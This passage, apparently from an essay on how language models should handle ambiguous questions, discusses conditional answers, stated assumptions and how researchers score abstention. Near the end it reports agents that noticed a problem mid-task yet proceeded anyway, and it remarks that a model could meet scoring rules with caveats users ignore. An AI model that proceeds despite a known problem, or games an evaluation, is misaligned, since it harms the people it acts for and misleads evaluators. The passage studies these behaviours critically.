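A model can avoid some of this dispute by stating the assumption it has added. If it replies that the Paulsons married on Flag Day, provided they celebrated on the anniversary itself, a strict reader can see what the passage leaves open and a lenient reader still gets an answer, without either having to know which rule the model follows.

This works best when the assumption could easily be false, the answer depends on it, and the user can check it. The question about the dog meets all three conditions. The owner can weigh the dog and do the multiplication, so the formula gives her nearly everything she wanted. Asking for the weight would also work, but she would have to wait for a second reply.

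A formula is less useful when the user doesn't know the missing values either. If a correct answer in Olivia's contest earns a points and a wrong one loses b, she got (29 + 10b) / (a + b) right. That helps someone who has the contest rules, but anyone else learns little more from it than that the problem doesn't give the scoring.

A conditional answer is useful only if its condition is easier to check than the answer itself, and some conditions just repeat the question. "The trial began on December 16 if it started as planned" is true, but it tells nothing to a user who wanted to know whether the trial started as planned. It would be better to tell her that the text gives only the expected date.

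Conditions can also burden the reader with what she already takes for granted. Someone who asks whether a two-year warranty covers a repair made eleven days before it expires doesn't want to hear that the answer assumes the usual calendar. Someone who reads that there are Algerians in Paris doesn't need a reminder that Paris is in France. If every reply listed such assumptions, users would probably start to skip them, including the few that mattered. A model should state an assumption only if a sensible reader might reject it and the answer would then change. If the reader lacks a fact, such as the date of Flag Day, the model should supply it as a fact, not as a condition.

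Researchers disagree on how to score these replies. Kirichenko and colleagues told their judge to count a reply as abstention if it expressed enough uncertainty or gave an answer for each possible meaning. Under that instruction, "France, assuming you mean the Paris in France" would probably pass as abstention. Tong and colleagues would classify it as an explicit assumption and score it below "I don't know".

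Their penalty makes sense for the dog, because a weight of 20 kg is arbitrary and an owner who skims the reply might give 100 mg to a terrier. The penalty makes less sense for Ali, because the assumption is very likely true and the user can see it. "France, assuming he lives in the French Paris" and "If he lives in the French Paris, France" give the same information, so it would be odd to reward one and penalise the other. A better scheme would depend on how likely the assumption is and what would happen if it were false.

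None of these experiments tested whether users notice a condition or act on it. A model could satisfy the scoring rules with a caveat that hardly anyone reads. One useful test would be to give people replies with a false assumption and count how many reject the answer.

Conditional answers are also of little use when a model acts on the user's behalf, since it can't make a payment "assuming this is the right account". It has to check, ask or hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports how models behaved in tasks where they should have held back after discovering a problem along the way. Claude Opus 4.7 held back in 79 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 68 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 63 per cent. The models observed the problem but went ahead anyway in another 18, 28 and 22 per cent of runs respectively.
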